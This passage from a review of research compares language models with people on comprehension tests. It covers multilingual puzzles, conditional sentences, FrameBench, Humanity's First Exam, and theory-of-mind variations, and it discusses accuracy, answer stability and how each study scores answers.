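| Chinese | 97% | 89% | 86% | 73% |
| Arabic | 95% | 77% | 79% | 74% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

People did about equally well in every language, so the translations can't have differed much in difficulty for them. The models matched people in only two of the 36 comparisons, GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian. No model did best in English. The researchers suggest that the way models split text into tokens may suit some languages better than others, but they didn't test this.

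The stability results were very different. Grok-3 was more stable than people in nine languages and about as stable in the other three. DeepSeek-V3 was more stable than people in seven languages, including Japanese, where it got only half the answers right. So it can't have been guessing in Japanese and must have repeated the same wrong answers. A model that said "yes" to everything would produce this pattern, since half the expected answers are "yes". So would a model that answered "yes" correctly on that half and "unclear" whenever the text didn't settle the matter, because the researchers counted "unclear" as wrong.

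The human scores may also be a little high. Moskvina and colleagues replaced 39 participants, some for failing simple attention checks or for taking less than a second or more than a minute to answer. This is normal practice in psychology, but it removes some of the careless answers that people give.

On the English puzzles, the best model's score rose from 83% with GPT-4 to 91% with Grok-3 and 100% with GPT-5. People scored from 73% to 94%, depending on who took part and whether they could reread the text. The 2024 result gave good reason to doubt the models of its time, but it is no longer evidence of a gap between people and the best models in English. The Japanese and Greek results are harder to discount because nobody has published GPT-5's scores on those versions.

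### When the literal answer counts as wrong

In ordinary conversation, people understand more than a sentence literally means. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, using "if" sentences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. They gave the sentences to 313 people and, in October and November 2025, to 25 models.

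In one item, Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and he doesn't mow it. Most people conclude that he didn't get the money, because they take "if" to mean "only if". In another, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven, and John isn't hungry. People are more inclined to conclude that the pizza is there anyway.

In standard logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. When p is false, the sentence is true whether q is true or false, so neither conclusion about the money or the pizza follows.

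The researchers counted the conversational answers as correct. People gave them more than 88% of the time for sentences like the one about the lawn, but only 57% of the time for sentences like the one about the pizza. The models did as well as people when the "if" part was true, and much worse when it was false. Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed strict logic and so scored low on both kinds of sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the conversational answer 11% of the time for the lawn type and 3% for the pizza type. Another eight read every "if" as "only if". One of these, Llama 3.3, scored 97% on the lawn type and 17% on the pizza type, apparently because it applied the same rule to both.

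Morosi and colleagues conclude that models handle literal meaning well but struggle with what people infer beyond it. The fixed strategies are the best evidence for this, since a reader who follows a conversation should treat the lawn and the pizza differently. The low scores are weaker evidence, because each question began "Based on what Mary says", which invites a strict reading, and because 43% of people's answers to the pizza type didn't match the "correct" one.

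Models can also judge sentences by a different standard when the instructions change. Rakshit and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o to rate how grammatical some difficult sentences were. With a neutral instruction, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.60 with people's. The correlation rose to 0.89 when GPT-4o was told to answer as a linguist who studies everyday usage. When told to answer as a specialist in formal syntax, it agreed with the formally correct verdict on five of seven sentences. Morosi and colleagues gave the models no instruction beyond the question, so their results show which reading the models give by default, but not whether the models can find the other one.

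### One verb in two situations

Models did much better in *FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, September 2026). In each question, a model sees two sentences with the same verb and has to choose which of them describes a particular situation, such as someone quitting a job, or answer "both" or "neither". One sentence might say that a man left the bank after talking with a friend, and the other that he left the bank at the age of sixty. A reader understands that in the second case he gave up a job there, although the sentence never mentions one.

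Yano and Sasano presented each pair of sentences in both orders and worded the instructions in five ways, so the test also measures whether irrelevant changes affect the answer. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across the five wordings for the models and across three annotators for people.

| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.3 ± 1.9 | 94.9 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 ± 0.2 | 97.5 ± 0.7 |
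| GPT-5 | 99.1 ± 0.2 | 96.3 ± 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.6 ± 0.3 | 99.1 ± 0.1 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, without intermediate reasoning | 68.6 ± 21.5 | 41.5 ± 11.0 |

The wording hardly mattered in English for the large models but mattered a great deal for the smallest Gemma model. The human scores come from the three annotators who helped select the questions, and Yano and Sasano kept only questions that at least two of them had answered correctly. Other people would probably score lower, which makes the models' lead more convincing. GPT-5 wrote the questions, which could have favoured it, but the overall pattern was similar on 100 extra questions that Gemini wrote.

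Some distinctions still led to errors. When asked which speaker got hurt, one who "grazed the wall with my knee" or one who "grazed my knee on the wall", Gemma 4 31B chose both, although only the second sentence describes an injury.

### Why these studies disagree

The age of the models explains only part of the disagreement. GPT-5 got every English puzzle right and scored higher than people on FrameBench, but it did badly on the "if" sentences.

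The larger reason is that the studies score answers by different standards. A model loses points in the kissing puzzles for assuming that someone returned a kiss, but loses them in the lawn question for not assuming that "if" means "only if". Readers who take the text literally will therefore do well on different tests from readers who infer what people usually mean, and neither habit alone amounts to understanding language. FrameBench avoids much of this conflict because each sentence gives enough context to make clear which situation it describes.

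The three studies in which models did worse than people are also not fully independent. Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada worked on all three, and the first two used the same puzzles. The results may still be right, but agreement among three unrelated teams using different questions would be stronger evidence.

### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google researchers in November, is the most thorough test of consistency in current models. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families. The four questions in a family test the same skill with different names, layouts or details. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times.

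Their strictest measure is the probability that a model gets a whole family right when it answers each of the four questions four times, which makes 16 answers. They estimate this from the six tries. If c of the six answers to a question were right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. The score for a family is the product of this fraction for its four questions. With six right answers, the fraction is 15/15, or 1, but with five it is only 5/15. A single mistake among a family's 24 answers therefore cuts its score from 1 to a third.

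The table shows the five best models. The last three columns give the strict score for three of the four broad types of question.

| Model | One try | All 16 right | Mathematics and symbols | Reasoning and language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 83.7% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
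| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 83.7% | 69.9% |

The five models averaged about 97% on one try and 86% on the strict measure. If errors were scattered at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. These models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's answers hardly varied between tries. On a typical draw of four answers to the same question, it got at least one right 97.9% of the time and all four right 97.5% of the time. Nearly all its lost points came from a few questions that it got wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from such questions and half from answers that changed between tries.

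About 73% of wrong answers had little to do with language and were mistakes in seeing, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. The top nine models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure for questions without pictures, and 64% to 89% for questions with them. Reasoning for longer also helped much more with text than with pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

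The reasoning and language column is the most relevant to comprehension, but it covers just 18 families, some of which include pictures. A model that failed two of them would score 88.9%. Only three families in the whole test are about implied meaning. *Humanity's First Exam* therefore gives good evidence that current models are unreliable at looking at pictures, but very little that they misunderstand sentences.

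The variants within a family also weren't always equally hard. In one family about space, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant while mostly getting the other three right. Kelly and colleagues had checked that its logic and answer were sound, but something about it was evidently harder for models.

About 8% of the wrong answers do bear on comprehension. In these, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle, overlooking a detail the researchers had changed.

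### The transparent bag, and a reply

GPT-3.5 made the same kind of mistake about the transparent bag of popcorn. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) responded to Michal Kosinski's finding that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-old children on classic tests of whether a person can tell what someone else wrongly believes. Kosinski argued that researchers had to either accept that the model could reason about other minds or reconsider the tests.

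Making the bag transparent was one of several changes Ullman made to the story of Sam, who finds popcorn in a bag labelled "chocolate". After each change, Sam should no longer expect chocolate. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 still gave to "chocolate".

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
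| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the average score. A machine that solves a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised the easy answers, and nobody should say it has learned 99% of multiplication. Ullman also rejects Kosinski's choice between two options because a test can be valid for people but not for machines, as with potemkin understanding.

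A wrong answer doesn't show which step went wrong, since a model might be able to reason about beliefs and still miss something else in the story. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by adding the missing steps one at a time. In a typical story, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. They ran every wording of each of the 14 stories 20 times.

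| What the story says | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90% |

GPT-4 scored 20%, where guessing would give 50%, so it was usually choosing the label. Explaining that people could see into the container made no difference. When the story said that Anna recognised the contents, GPT-4 could usually work out what she wanted despite the label. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was failing to make the ordinary inference that someone who looks into a transparent container will know what it holds.

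Keller and Eisenmann explain the gap by noting that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. That may be part of the reason, but it can't explain all of Ullman's results, because a model doesn't need to have seen anything to understand that a friend told Sam what was in the bag, or that Sam wrote the label herself.

Pi and colleagues' reply therefore weakens the claim that GPT-4 had no ability to reason about beliefs, since the failures they studied mostly came from an earlier step. But it doesn't show that GPT-4 understood the story, because recognising ice cream in a transparent container is part of understanding it, and the added sentence meant the model didn't have to do that. Pi and colleagues say that models still fell short of robust, human-like reasoning about other minds. Adding the sentence helped GPT-3.5 much less than GPT-4, raising its score from 22% to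 54%.

Ullman's own results also show that a small formatting change could alter GPT-3.5's answers. An early version of the paper reported that the transparent bag changed the model's answer about what Sam loves eating. Ullman later found that an extra space before one of the sentences had caused the change. The model gave "popcorn" the higher probability when there was one space and "chocolate" when there were two.

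### Whether people would be fully consistent

An extra space wouldn't change a person's answer, but people aren't fully consistent either. Only 51 of Dentella and colleagues' 400 participants got every answer right. In the twelve-language study, two of the three models answered repeated questions more consistently than people did in most languages.

Rakshit and colleagues think it is unhelpful to compare the stability of people and models. People get tired, lose interest and learn from earlier questions. They can also remember their earlier answers, while a model that starts afresh each time cannot. A model's stability depends largely on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses among possible tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always chooses the most probable token, so its answers hardly vary, whether or not it understands the question. High stability is therefore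 poor evidence of understanding. Low stability at an ordinary temperature is more informative, because it means the model gives substantial probability to incompatible answers.

Nobody has tested people on the strict version of *Humanity's First Exam*. Four people tried one question from each family, once, with pen and paper. They got 90.8% right, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three of the four could answer. None of the errors came from faults in the questions. In the larger set these questions came from, three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

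If people were right 90.8% of the time and their errors were random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because people, like models, tend to fail on particular questions. But it could easily be below GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%, so most people would probably also fail a test that required perfect consistency.

The kind of error matters more than the total number. Many human errors are lapses that disappear on a second look. In Rakshit and colleagues' survey, people who could reread the puzzles scored 12 points higher than those who couldn't. GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors are mostly not lapses, since it nearly always answered wrongly again when asked the same question.
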